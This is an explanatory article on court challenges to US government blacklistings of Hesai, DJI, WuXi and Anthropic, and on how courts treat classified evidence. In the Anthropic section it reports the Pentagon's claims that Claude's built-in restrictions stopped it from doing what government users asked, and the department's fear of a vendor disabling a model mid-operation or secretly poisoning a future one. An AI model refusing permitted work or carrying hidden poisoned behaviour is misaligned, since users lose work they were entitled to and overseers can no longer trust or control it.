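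Eleven days before the hearing, the department asked for a postponement, saying it had new information. In October it took Hesai off the list and immediately put it back. The original listing had rested on one statutory ground, affiliation with China's industry ministry, while the new one rested on four. The department also made a separate finding that Hesai contributed to China's defence industry, a finding it had earlier considered unnecessary. In July 2025 the trial judge upheld the new listing on the evidence. He did not decide whether Hesai should have had a chance to reply first, because he thought a reply would have made no difference.

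The appeals court reversed that decision on August 18, 2026. It first had to identify an interest that the Constitution protects. Ralls had owned wind farms, but Hesai had lost no property, so it relied on a doctrine called stigma-plus. Under this doctrine, official damage to a reputation triggers due process rights when it comes with a loss of legal status, but not by itself. The doctrine goes back to a 1971 case in which a police chief had posted notices in a Wisconsin town's liquor shops forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. The Supreme Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing, and later explained that this was because the notices had both disgraced her and barred her from buying alcohol.

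A business loses status if the government automatically excludes it from some category of public contracts, or stigmatises it so badly that it can barely carry on its trade. Hesai relied on the automatic exclusion. The department did not dispute the harm to Hesai's reputation, but objected that the company had not named any contract, grant or loan that it wanted. Garcia answered that losing the right to compete on equal terms was enough, since the Supreme Court had not asked whether the woman in Wisconsin planned to buy alcohol. He did not decide whether the same would apply to a company that had disclaimed any interest in federal work, or whose business had almost nothing to do with such work. That question might matter to some of the consumer companies now on the list.

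The department then argued that the list serves national security, so any hearing could wait until after the listing. The court had rejected a similar argument from the State Department in 2001. National security may limit what the government has to disclose, but it does not by itself explain why the government cannot give a warning. The department's lawyers also worried that a company with advance notice might spin off assets or conceal its owners. That concern is reasonable in some cases, and the Supreme Court once allowed officials to seize a yacht without notice because someone could have moved or hidden it. But the department had not explained how a publicly traded company would do something comparable. Hesai had also been on the list for more than eight months when the department relisted it, so it already knew of officials' interest.

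The department's last defence was that Hesai had not shown what it would have submitted, or how that would have changed the result. Garcia refused to assume that a reply would have been useless. Hesai knew about the original listing, but before October it could not have responded to the grounds and evidence that the department was about to add. The court had reasoned the same way about the Iranian groups in 2001, when it had no reason to think that their evidence would have changed the Secretary's mind but could not presume that it wouldn't have.

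As in the terrorist cases, the court sent the matter back to the department without cancelling the 2024 listing, and Hesai stayed on the list. The department had listed Hesai again in June 2026, two months before the ruling, so cancelling the older listing would have achieved little.

### Why DJI lost the same argument

Four days before the Hesai ruling, the same judge rejected a due process claim from DJI, which dominates the world market for consumer drones. The department had listed DJI repeatedly since October 2022, each time without advance notice. DJI faced the same exclusion from federal contracts as Hesai, but DJI's appeal relied only on the claim that the stigma had largely shut it out of its business (Garcia, 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*).

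A company that doesn't rely on automatic exclusion must show that the listing has largely shut it out of its business, which is much harder to prove. The court had once accepted such a claim from a dairy company that did almost all its business with the government. DJI could show that two large customers had stopped buying and that several states had banned their agencies from using its drones, but it was still the market leader. The judges held that DJI had forfeited the argument about automatic exclusion by not making it. Hesai's lawyers chose that better argument, though the two companies were in much the same legal position.

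DJI also challenged the evidence. The department had found that DJI was receiving help from China's military planning apparatus, because a Chinese planning agency had recognised it as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". The department cited a news article saying that such centres enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI replied that the article showed only that it was eligible for them. The court thought the department's inference reasonable, which is all the law requires. It also rejected DJI's complaint that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same recognition but were not on the list, because the department had never considered those companies and so had not treated similar cases inconsistently.

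DJI won on one point, which concerned secrecy. Both sides agreed that the department also had to find that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. In the report DJI received, officials had blacked out everything in the section on this finding except the heading. The trial judge had the full version but did not read it, and upheld the finding based on facts from elsewhere in the unclassified record. The appeals court reversed this part of the ruling because judges can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. The hidden reasons might have had nothing to do with the facts the government's lawyers were now citing.

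The trial judge can now read the classified version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of it. DJI may still lose on evidence it never sees, but the judge can't uphold the finding without reading the department's actual reasons.

### Xiaomi, WuXi and the misread percentage

Companies have done best when the department's sources are public and its officials have misread them. The phone maker Xiaomi won a case of this kind in March 2021. The judge said the department's errors did "not inspire confidence" in the care behind its decision. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted that passage in WuXi AppTec's 2026 lawsuit.

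WuXi tests and manufactures drugs for other companies, and about 70 per cent of its revenue comes from American customers. To stay off the Defense Department's list, it briefed officials in August 2024 and answered their questions, and it did not appear on the list published the following January. In 2025 it asked for another meeting, which took place in November. By then, without the company's knowledge, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had told Congress that the department should list it. In February 2026 the department released a list that included WuXi and withdrew it about an hour later. WuXi requested the reasoning under the Freedom of Information Act and received nothing. On June 8 it wrote to Feinberg to dispute the February justification, and a few hours later the department listed it again with the same one-sentence justification.

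WuXi sued within days and only then saw the internal report behind that sentence. Officials had concluded that a fund linked to a Chinese state aviation company owned 5.32 per cent of WuXi. In fact, the fund had invested 5.32 per cent of its own money in WuXi shares. WuXi calculated that a 5.32 per cent stake in the company would have been worth about $850 million, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. The fund's actual holding was worth about $200,000.

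The department's other two grounds were also weak. Officials cited a Chinese government table of approved drug studies to claim that WuXi conducted research with universities and a hospital tied to the military. The table listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The applicants were mostly international drug companies, and the study at the military hospital belonged to Novo Nordisk. Boasberg observed that the department's logic would also make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company, since the table listed it as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of the same Chinese universities.

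On August 7 he barred the department from enforcing the listing while the case continued. He accepted that courts should defer heavily to the executive on national security, but he would not accept findings that misdescribed their own sources. He did not rule on WuXi's due process claim. He noted that the department had not relied on classified intelligence. In an earlier sanctions case, another judge had refused an injunction partly because the government's decision might rest on a large classified file. WuXi's victory is therefore weak evidence of how a company would do if the government's best evidence were secret.

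### What does winning change?

The Pentagon removed WuXi from its list in November 2026 to comply with the injunction, but "without prejudice to relisting" it on other grounds, according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the White House budget office could still restrict WuXi under the BIOSECURE Act through a process that does not depend on the Pentagon's list.

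Hesai's victory helps the company less in the short run. The department has listed it three times, on different grounds, and the appeals court ruled on the second listing after the third had appeared. An agency that must issue a new list every year can easily replace a listing before the courts finish reviewing it. But the court refused to let the new list end the case, reasoning that an old listing may keep hurting a company's reputation and that the department might again fail to give notice, as it may already have done in June.

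Relisting also gives officials a chance to add grounds. If each ground is sufficient by itself, a company has to defeat all of them, as WuXi did, so every added ground makes a listing harder to overturn. Congress has made adding grounds easier by broadening the definition. Relisting can still be legitimate, because a company may have real military ties that officials documented badly the first time, and the statute requires the department to use the latest information. A judge who prohibited relisting altogether would be deciding which companies are dangerous, which judges are poorly placed to do.

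The stronger argument for the Hesai ruling is that it moves disclosure to a point where it can prevent harm. Congress already required a published reason, but WuXi's said only that the Chinese state indirectly owned the company. WuXi needed the report to find the mistake about the fund. If officials had sent it the unclassified parts before the listing, it could have pointed out the error in a short letter. Instead, customers began cancelling projects within weeks. Some started moving their work to competitors, and they are unlikely to return because switching drug manufacturers can require new tests and regulatory filings. The government is generally immune from claims for such losses, so WuXi cannot expect to recover them even if it wins the whole case.

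The FDA Law Blog's *WuXi AppTec’s 1260H Listing Brings the BIOSECURE Act Back to Center Stage* (2026) reports that the June 2026 notice gives listed companies a formal way to ask for reconsideration. They can use it only after the list is published and their customers have seen it. Under the 2010 People's Mojahedin ruling, the process would also be inadequate if a company could submit its own documents but not see the government's.

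Because officials had redacted the finding, earlier disclosure would not have helped DJI respond to it. If officials put their main reasoning in the classified part of a report, a company that receives everything Hesai was entitled to may still have only a heading to respond to.

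## What happened when the target was an AI company?

In March 2026 the Defense Department excluded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, from its supply chain as a national security risk. Two federal courts reviewed the department's actions and reached opposite results. In August a trial judge in San Francisco ruled that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them in public and should have heard its side before acting. In September a divided D.C. Circuit, the court that had decided Ralls and Hesai, ruled that the exclusion was lawful and that notice afterwards was enough.

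There were two cases because the department had relied on two overlapping statutes, and Congress had required challenges under one of them to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

### Two contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the software itself could pick a target and launch a strike.

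In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". The department did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful operations. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also made the case publicly in a long essay and a newspaper interview.

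On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company, and that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He did not sign the formal determination until March 3. Anthropic learned of it the next day and sued in both courts on March 9.

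### Two statutes

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried that global supply chains had left military networks open to attack through counterfeit parts or malicious code. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power. Lin's order describes the older statute, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the newer one.

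| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating information technology |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
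| Warning to the company | None required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision |
| Room for secrecy or delay | The department may limit disclosure in some circumstances | The agency may postpone notice for an urgent national security interest, but must give it as soon as practicable |
| Where to sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

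Section 4713 is better for a company on notice because it provides for a warning, but § 3252 is better on the definition because it requires officials to connect the company to an adversary. Lin presumed that Congress left prior notice out of § 3252 because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no due process rights.

Congress required checks inside the government in place of notice. The Secretary must consult procurement officials, make the written finding, and tell the relevant congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

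### The four-page memorandum

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March. On August 27 she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, ruling without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

She wrote that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He finished the memorandum on March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The regulations called for an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025, but the department had not shown that it had changed the rule.

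He worried most that Anthropic might interfere during a military operation. If the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines, he wrote, it could disable Claude or alter its behaviour while troops were depending on it. He said the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it hands over a finished model, it cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off, because the model runs on systems that Anthropic cannot reach. A deployed model also does not change by itself, so an update means training a new model to replace the old one. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it.

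The government gradually abandoned the claim. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second sworn declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the department's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern", and that it feared Anthropic might secretly poison a future model.

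Prior notice can correct this kind of mistake. Anthropic had known for months that the department disliked its contract terms, but nobody had told the company that officials believed it could access their systems. It learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. A letter from its engineers in February could have explained how the department's own installation worked. Lin cited Ralls for this point.

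Lin took the rest of her due process reasoning from Hesai, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. Anthropic could invoke the stigma-plus doctrine as Hesai had, because it too had lost the right to compete for government work. It estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but by then Lin had already suspended the measures.

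The government also argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue after the designation. Lin answered that officials need a strong reason to act before hearing from the party affected, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money. A risk from future models did not qualify, because the department decides when to install them. She accepted that officials will often be able to use § 3252 without advance warning, when the supplier is foreign or the danger is urgent.

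The department's one argument based on secrecy was that § 3252 allows it to limit disclosure. But it gave no evidence that sensitive information had stopped it from warning Anthropic, and it had filed the entire administrative record on the court's public docket.

### Was it retaliation?

Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

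Much of Anthropic's evidence came from what officials had written. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and of corporate virtue-signalling. In his memorandum, Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. A regulator with experienced lawyers would rarely put anything like this in writing, so a company that suspected a hidden motive would usually have much less evidence to show a judge.

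The department denied that it had acted because of Anthropic's speech. Its lawyers argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without comment. They added that officials who wanted to punish criticism would hardly have kept negotiating after it appeared.

Lin thought the negotiations were evidence against the claim that Anthropic was a threat. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here." She could not see why he would write that to a company he had just called an unacceptable threat. Hegseth had also considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and from April the government was discussing joint work on Anthropic's new Mythos model in several sensitive areas. She concluded that the determination was meant to make a public example of the company.

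She also ruled that the designation did not fit the statute, because Congress had written § 3252 for covert tampering and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The department's lawyers argued that distrust of the company was enough, and that judges should defer most when officials predict a supply chain risk. Lin replied that even maximum deference could not help the department, because it had given no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for his order to contractors.

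Lin's findings about Congress show how a reporting duty can fail even when no classified material is involved. Hegseth sent six committees identical letters, on time, stating that less intrusive measures were not available. The law required him to discuss the measures he had considered, but none of the letters did, so the committees could not learn from them whether anyone had considered a milder option. The government called such errors harmless. Lin noted that Congress's failure to ask for more could not show what it would have done if properly briefed.

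Lin found that the designation violated both the statute and the Constitution, so she decided to cancel it. The D.C. Circuit had not canceled the designation in Hesai. But the government won on some points, including the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief for the government in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, but objected that she had given too little weight to the military's uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a tool that a mission depends on.

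### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The D.C. Circuit had leaned towards the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running summary of the case, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

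The department argued in its brief that Hegseth had made a prediction about national security, and that deference to such predictions is "at its apex", Law&Crime reported. At the May hearing, two of the three judges seemed to agree. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worrying that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

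On September 25 Katsas, joined by Rao, ruled for the department. He found "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. He wrote that the department could not be sure that Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

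Katsas was concerned with how the model would behave as delivered, so he did not need to find that Anthropic could access it after deployment. He described the written constitution that Anthropic uses in training to give Claude principles, and quoted Amodei's description of Claude's "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic presents this training as a safety measure, but it can give a military customer that disagrees with some of those values reason to doubt that the product will follow orders.

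The majority rejected the due process claim because the department had "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then let it contest the decision. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes a slower process, in which the company received notice on March 4 and the determination on March 19. In both accounts, Anthropic could not reply before the exclusion took effect. The department relied on the clause that lets it postpone notice in urgent cases. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, describes the ruling as upholding an immediate blacklisting on urgent national security grounds.

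That is hard to reconcile with Hesai, in which other judges of the same court had decided five weeks earlier that a general appeal to national security cannot excuse a lack of warning. The rulings are consistent only if the department had a specific reason to hurry. It could point to an ongoing military conflict and a supplier whose product was already in use. But it allowed up to 180 days to remove that product, and Anthropic argued that an urgent danger would not have left Claude running for six months. The department might answer that replacing software in working systems takes time however dangerous the software is. Even so, it could easily have allowed a week or two of that period for a written reply.

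On free speech, Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for favouring more regulation of AI. Lin had defined the relevant speech differently, as the company's public campaign about the negotiations.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote the Ralls opinion, dissented. She had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. That would be an odd ground for dissent, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

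### Why did the courts disagree?

The judges reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed the President's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which the government barely tried to defend. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from one department's supply chain. A judge is more likely to see punishment in a ban that extends to a contractor's private business with Anthropic than in a department's choice of software for its own systems.

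The wording of the statutes also helped the government in Washington. Section 4713 does not contain the word "adversary", and a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does, in an everyday sense, manipulate its design. Congress probably did not mean that, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now cannot tell what counts as a supply chain risk.

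The evidence seems to have differed less. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also drew the department's reasons largely from an under secretary's memorandum. But Lin examined what appear to be the same incidents more closely. The refusals she examined occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security users. The dispute about the overseas operation began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

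Lin could go into such detail partly because she is a trial judge. She received sworn statements about how the department installs and tests Claude, and admitted Michael's March 4 email as evidence of bad faith even though the department had left it out of the official record. Section 4713 cases skip the trial court, as CFIUS cases have since 2018.

None of this fully explains the result, because Henderson had the same statute and record as her two colleagues and disagreed with them. The choice of statute also can't settle the due process question, since the Fifth Amendment applies under both. The remaining difference is how much each judge would accept on the executive's word. Lin asked for some reason to think that this particular company would sabotage its product, while the majority asked whether the department had reasonable grounds to be unsure about the product and left the Secretary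 to balance the risks of a new technology.

### Deference and opaque models

The majority's approach suits a buyer of a product that nobody fully understands. Developers cannot reliably predict what a large language model will do in every situation, and tests cover only the situations that testers thought of. If the supplier openly says it trained the model to hold certain values, and those values conflict with the buyer's plans, a commander might reasonably not want to wait for a failure in combat before acting.

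But this kind of uncertainty applies to every supplier. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If unpredictability is enough to justify an exclusion, officials could exclude any AI company, and a court could not tell a real worry from a grudge. In the government's argument, distrust set Anthropic apart, and the department said this distrust came partly from the company's statements to the press.

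Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* sees a conflict between the Supreme Court's deference in Trump v. Hawaii, the travel-ban case, and its ruling a year later in Department of Commerce v. New York. In the later case, the Court rejected an agency's official explanation because it did not match how the agency had actually reached its decision. As its title suggests, the article's answer is that judges should defer when officials have used their expertise. By that test, the misunderstanding about access counts heavily against the department, because it concerned a plain fact about the department's own computers. The worry about hidden behaviour in future models is a more natural subject for expert judgement, but the department made it the main reason only after its first reason had failed.

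On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argues that he skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and the court's own precedents. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in mid-November.

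In California, the government had appealed Lin's provisional March order to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule. MeriTalk wrote in April that, in practice, the split left Anthropic excluded from Defense Department contracts but free to work with other agencies. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion from Defense Department contracts.

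### A purchase, not a licence

Both cases concerned what the government buys. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another one. Nobody barred the company from training a model, releasing it, or selling it to the public. A hybrid regulator that refused a licence or blocked a release would take away much more, and under Mathews v. Eldridge a heavier loss calls for more process. Judges might also be less willing to defer, since the government could no longer say that it was only choosing its own tools.

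Hegseth blurred the distinction between purchasing and regulation by trying to use the government's buying power to control what private companies did with each other. Lin treated that as regulation and declined to apply the looser free-speech test that governs ordinary contracting decisions. Barring an AI company from dealing with military suppliers could hurt it nearly as much as refusing it a licence.

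The public record also made this case unusually easy to argue. Anthropic could refute Michael's memorandum because it eventually got to read all four pages. If he had put the claim about access in a classified annex, the company could not have corrected it.

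## How do courts handle evidence that one side may not see?

American judges have no standard procedure for evidence that only the government may see. Depending on the statute and on what officials ask for, a judge may exclude the evidence, read it privately, require a summary for the other side, or hear from a lawyer with a security clearance. In some important cases, judges have avoided the choice by relying only on the public evidence.

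The table lists the methods roughly from the least protective of the affected party to the most.

| Method | Who sees the secret evidence | Who can argue about it | What the judge can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-secrets privilege | Only the government, and sometimes the judge | The other side, without having seen it | Reject the government's claim, exclude the evidence, or dismiss the case |
| Ex parte, in camera review | The judge | Only the government | Rely on the evidence, give it little weight, or sometimes order disclosure |
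| Unclassified summary | The judge sees everything, and the company sees the gist | The company, on the gist | Rule that the summary is inadequate |
| Cleared counsel | The judge and the company's lawyer | The lawyer, who cannot tell the client what it contains | Decide after hearing both sides |
| Court-appointed outside lawyer | The judge and the appointed lawyer | The appointed lawyer, who does not represent the target | Approve, change or refuse the government's request |

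### The state-secrets privilege

The state-secrets privilege lets the government keep information out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. In the leading case, United States v. Reynolds (1953), the widows of civilians killed in a military plane crash sued the government, as Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Zubaydah* recounts. They wanted the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it and held that a judge need not always read a disputed document, even in private, if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger to security. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed nothing about the secret equipment on board.

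The state secrets privilege can cover even information that has been reported publicly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine*, Zubaydah, a Guantanamo detainee, wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a secret CIA site, allegedly in Poland. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, doubted that the privilege protected a location that other sources had already disclosed. The Supreme Court disagreed in March 2022, holding that official confirmation could itself do harm. It also noted that Zubaydah had suggested he had little need to prove the location. Howe, in *Fractured majority allows government to withhold information on torture*, thought the decision could make the privilege easier to use.

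A day later the Court decided *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022), in which members of a Muslim community in California accused the FBI of spying on them illegally. The trial judge had dismissed most of their claims because litigating them might expose secrets. The Ninth Circuit revived the claims, reasoning that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), under which a judge reads surveillance material in private, had replaced the privilege in such cases. The Supreme Court unanimously held that FISA had left the privilege intact, but it did not decide whether the FBI's evidence was privileged or whether the trial judge should have dismissed the claims. *State Secrets Sidestep*, a Cato Institute article, lists other questions that the two rulings left open, including when a claim of privilege can end an entire case and how far judges should defer to officials' predictions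 of harm.

Regulators have less use for the privilege than the FBI did. A regulator defending an order needs evidence to support it, and can't rely on evidence it has withdrawn from the case. The Defense Department had a similar problem with DJI, when the appeals court refused to uphold a finding whose reasons officials had blacked out. Officials who need secret evidence to win will usually prefer to have a judge read it in private.

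### A judge reading alone

Congress provided for courts to review evidence privately (ex parte and in camera) in CFIUS cases. FISA has an older and more detailed version of this procedure, and Judge Henderson explained how it works in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (2022).

China Telecom (Americas), a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, carried American phone and internet traffic under authorisations from the Federal Communications Commission. In April 2020 several government agencies recommended that the commission revoke them. The agencies supplied a classified exhibit based on electronic surveillance of the company. FISA requires the government to warn a target before using such evidence against it, so China Telecom knew the evidence existed. It asked to see the evidence and the applications for the surveillance. The Attorney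 General then swore that disclosure, or a hearing with both sides present, would harm national security, and a trial judge read the material alone.

A judge deciding whether surveillance was legal can order material disclosed to the target on two grounds. The judge may order disclosure if it is necessary to determine accurately whether the surveillance was legal. Even if the surveillance was legal, the judge must disclose whatever due process requires. China Telecom invoked both grounds, and the judge rejected both in September 2021.

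The commission revoked the authorisations two months later. China Telecom appealed against both decisions, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation on the unclassified evidence alone. Henderson then dismissed the surveillance dispute as moot and vacated the trial judge's order. The case therefore produced no appellate ruling on how much surveillance evidence a regulator must share.

Private review works best for questions that a judge can answer from the documents alone, such as whether officials obtained the right authorisation. It is much worse at catching a plausible mistake. A judge reading alone would have had little reason to question the 5.32 per cent figure in WuXi's case, but WuXi could question it because it knew who its shareholders were.

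Judges who read secret documents also rarely overrule the decision to classify them. In 2012 Judge Richard Roberts ordered the US Trade Representative to release a classified document because the government had not properly justified classifying it. The Federation of American Scientists' *When Can a Court Reject an Agency Classification Claim?* describes the order as a kind of rebuff that officials had not seen in many years. The government's lawyers all but argued on appeal that judges have no power to overrule a classification decision. The appeals court reversed the order in 2013.

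### Summaries and cleared lawyers

The most generous American ruling on secret evidence in an administrative case involved the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon. In February 2004 federal agents searched its offices in a financial crime investigation, and the next day the Treasury froze its assets, according to the Charity & Security Network. The Treasury later designated it a supporter of terrorism, relying partly on classified evidence.

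The Ninth Circuit ruled in September 2011 and amended its opinion in February 2012. It held that the Treasury could use classified information, according to the court's summary, reprinted in Georgetown Law's *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep't of Treasury*. But it also held that the Treasury had violated due process by failing to give the charity adequate notice of its reasons, and by using the classified evidence without offering either an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance.

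The judges thought these safeguards would usually place little burden on the government. An unclassified summary, by definition, contains no classified information, and the government has already decided to trust a cleared lawyer with secrets. They accepted that either safeguard might be too risky in a particular case. Officials would add that a clearance shows only that someone is trustworthy, and that every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

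Neither a summary of the evidence nor a security-cleared lawyer fully replaces seeing the evidence. Suppose a secret file contains an informant's claim that a charity sent money to a particular man. A summary that names the man lets the charity look for the payment and explain it, but if only one person knew about the payment, the summary also identifies the informant. Officials may then shorten the summary to "links to terrorism", which is too vague to rebut. A cleared lawyer would see the original claim but couldn't ask the charity's bookkeeper about it.

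Al Haramain stayed on the list because the court found enough evidence for two of the Treasury's three reasons and held that the procedural violations had not affected the result. In Ralls and Hesai, the D.C. Circuit was less willing to assume that such violations made no difference.

The government decided in June 2012 not to ask the Supreme Court to review the Ninth Circuit's decision, so the decision binds only courts in that circuit. The D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges to CFIUS, has not adopted the rule on summaries and lawyers with security clearances. When it upheld China Telecom's revocation, it cited its own 2004 decision that officials could take away pilots' certificates without showing the pilots the classified evidence.

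### Outside lawyers in the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may use wiretaps and other surveillance for intelligence purposes. The government is normally the only party, because a target who was warned could evade the surveillance. Since 2015, the court has had a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances, any of whom it can appoint as an amicus curiae, or friend of the court. It must appoint one when a case raises a novel or significant legal question, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate.

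An outside lawyer can change the result. In 2018 the court was reviewing Section 702, the part of FISA that lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The appointed lawyers argued that the FBI's rules for searching those communications were inadequate, partly because agents did not have to record which searches concerned Americans. Judge Boasberg, who later ruled for WuXi, agreed. An appeals panel upheld the part of his decision on record-keeping, and the FBI changed its rules.

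Most requests never get this kind of scrutiny, because an ordinary application about one target raises no new legal question. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024* reports that the surveillance court received 352 applications that year. The Administrative Office must publish the number and names of the outside lawyers appointed each year, and the number of times the court found an appointment inappropriate. Those figures can show whether the court is using its panel, but not whether the lawyers' arguments affected its decisions.

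In 2024 Congress strengthened the requirement for an outside lawyer in the court's yearly review of Section 702 surveillance. The court must now appoint one unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. But Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026. Collection continues under a one-year approval that the court gave in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In November intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law, but by mid-month legislators had not decided whether to do so through the annual defence bill.

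The outside lawyer advises the court and does not represent the target, who may never learn there was a case. This makes using an outside lawyer hard to rank against providing a summary, which gives the affected party less information but lets it answer for itself. The public also depends on the government to release the court's decisions. The ODNI, which oversees American intelligence agencies, reported that one approval from March 2025 became public that September. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the Trump administration of breaking the law to keep a critical ruling hidden.

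### Deciding without the secret evidence

Judges can also set the classified file aside and decide whether the public evidence is enough on its own, as the D.C. Circuit did in China Telecom's case.

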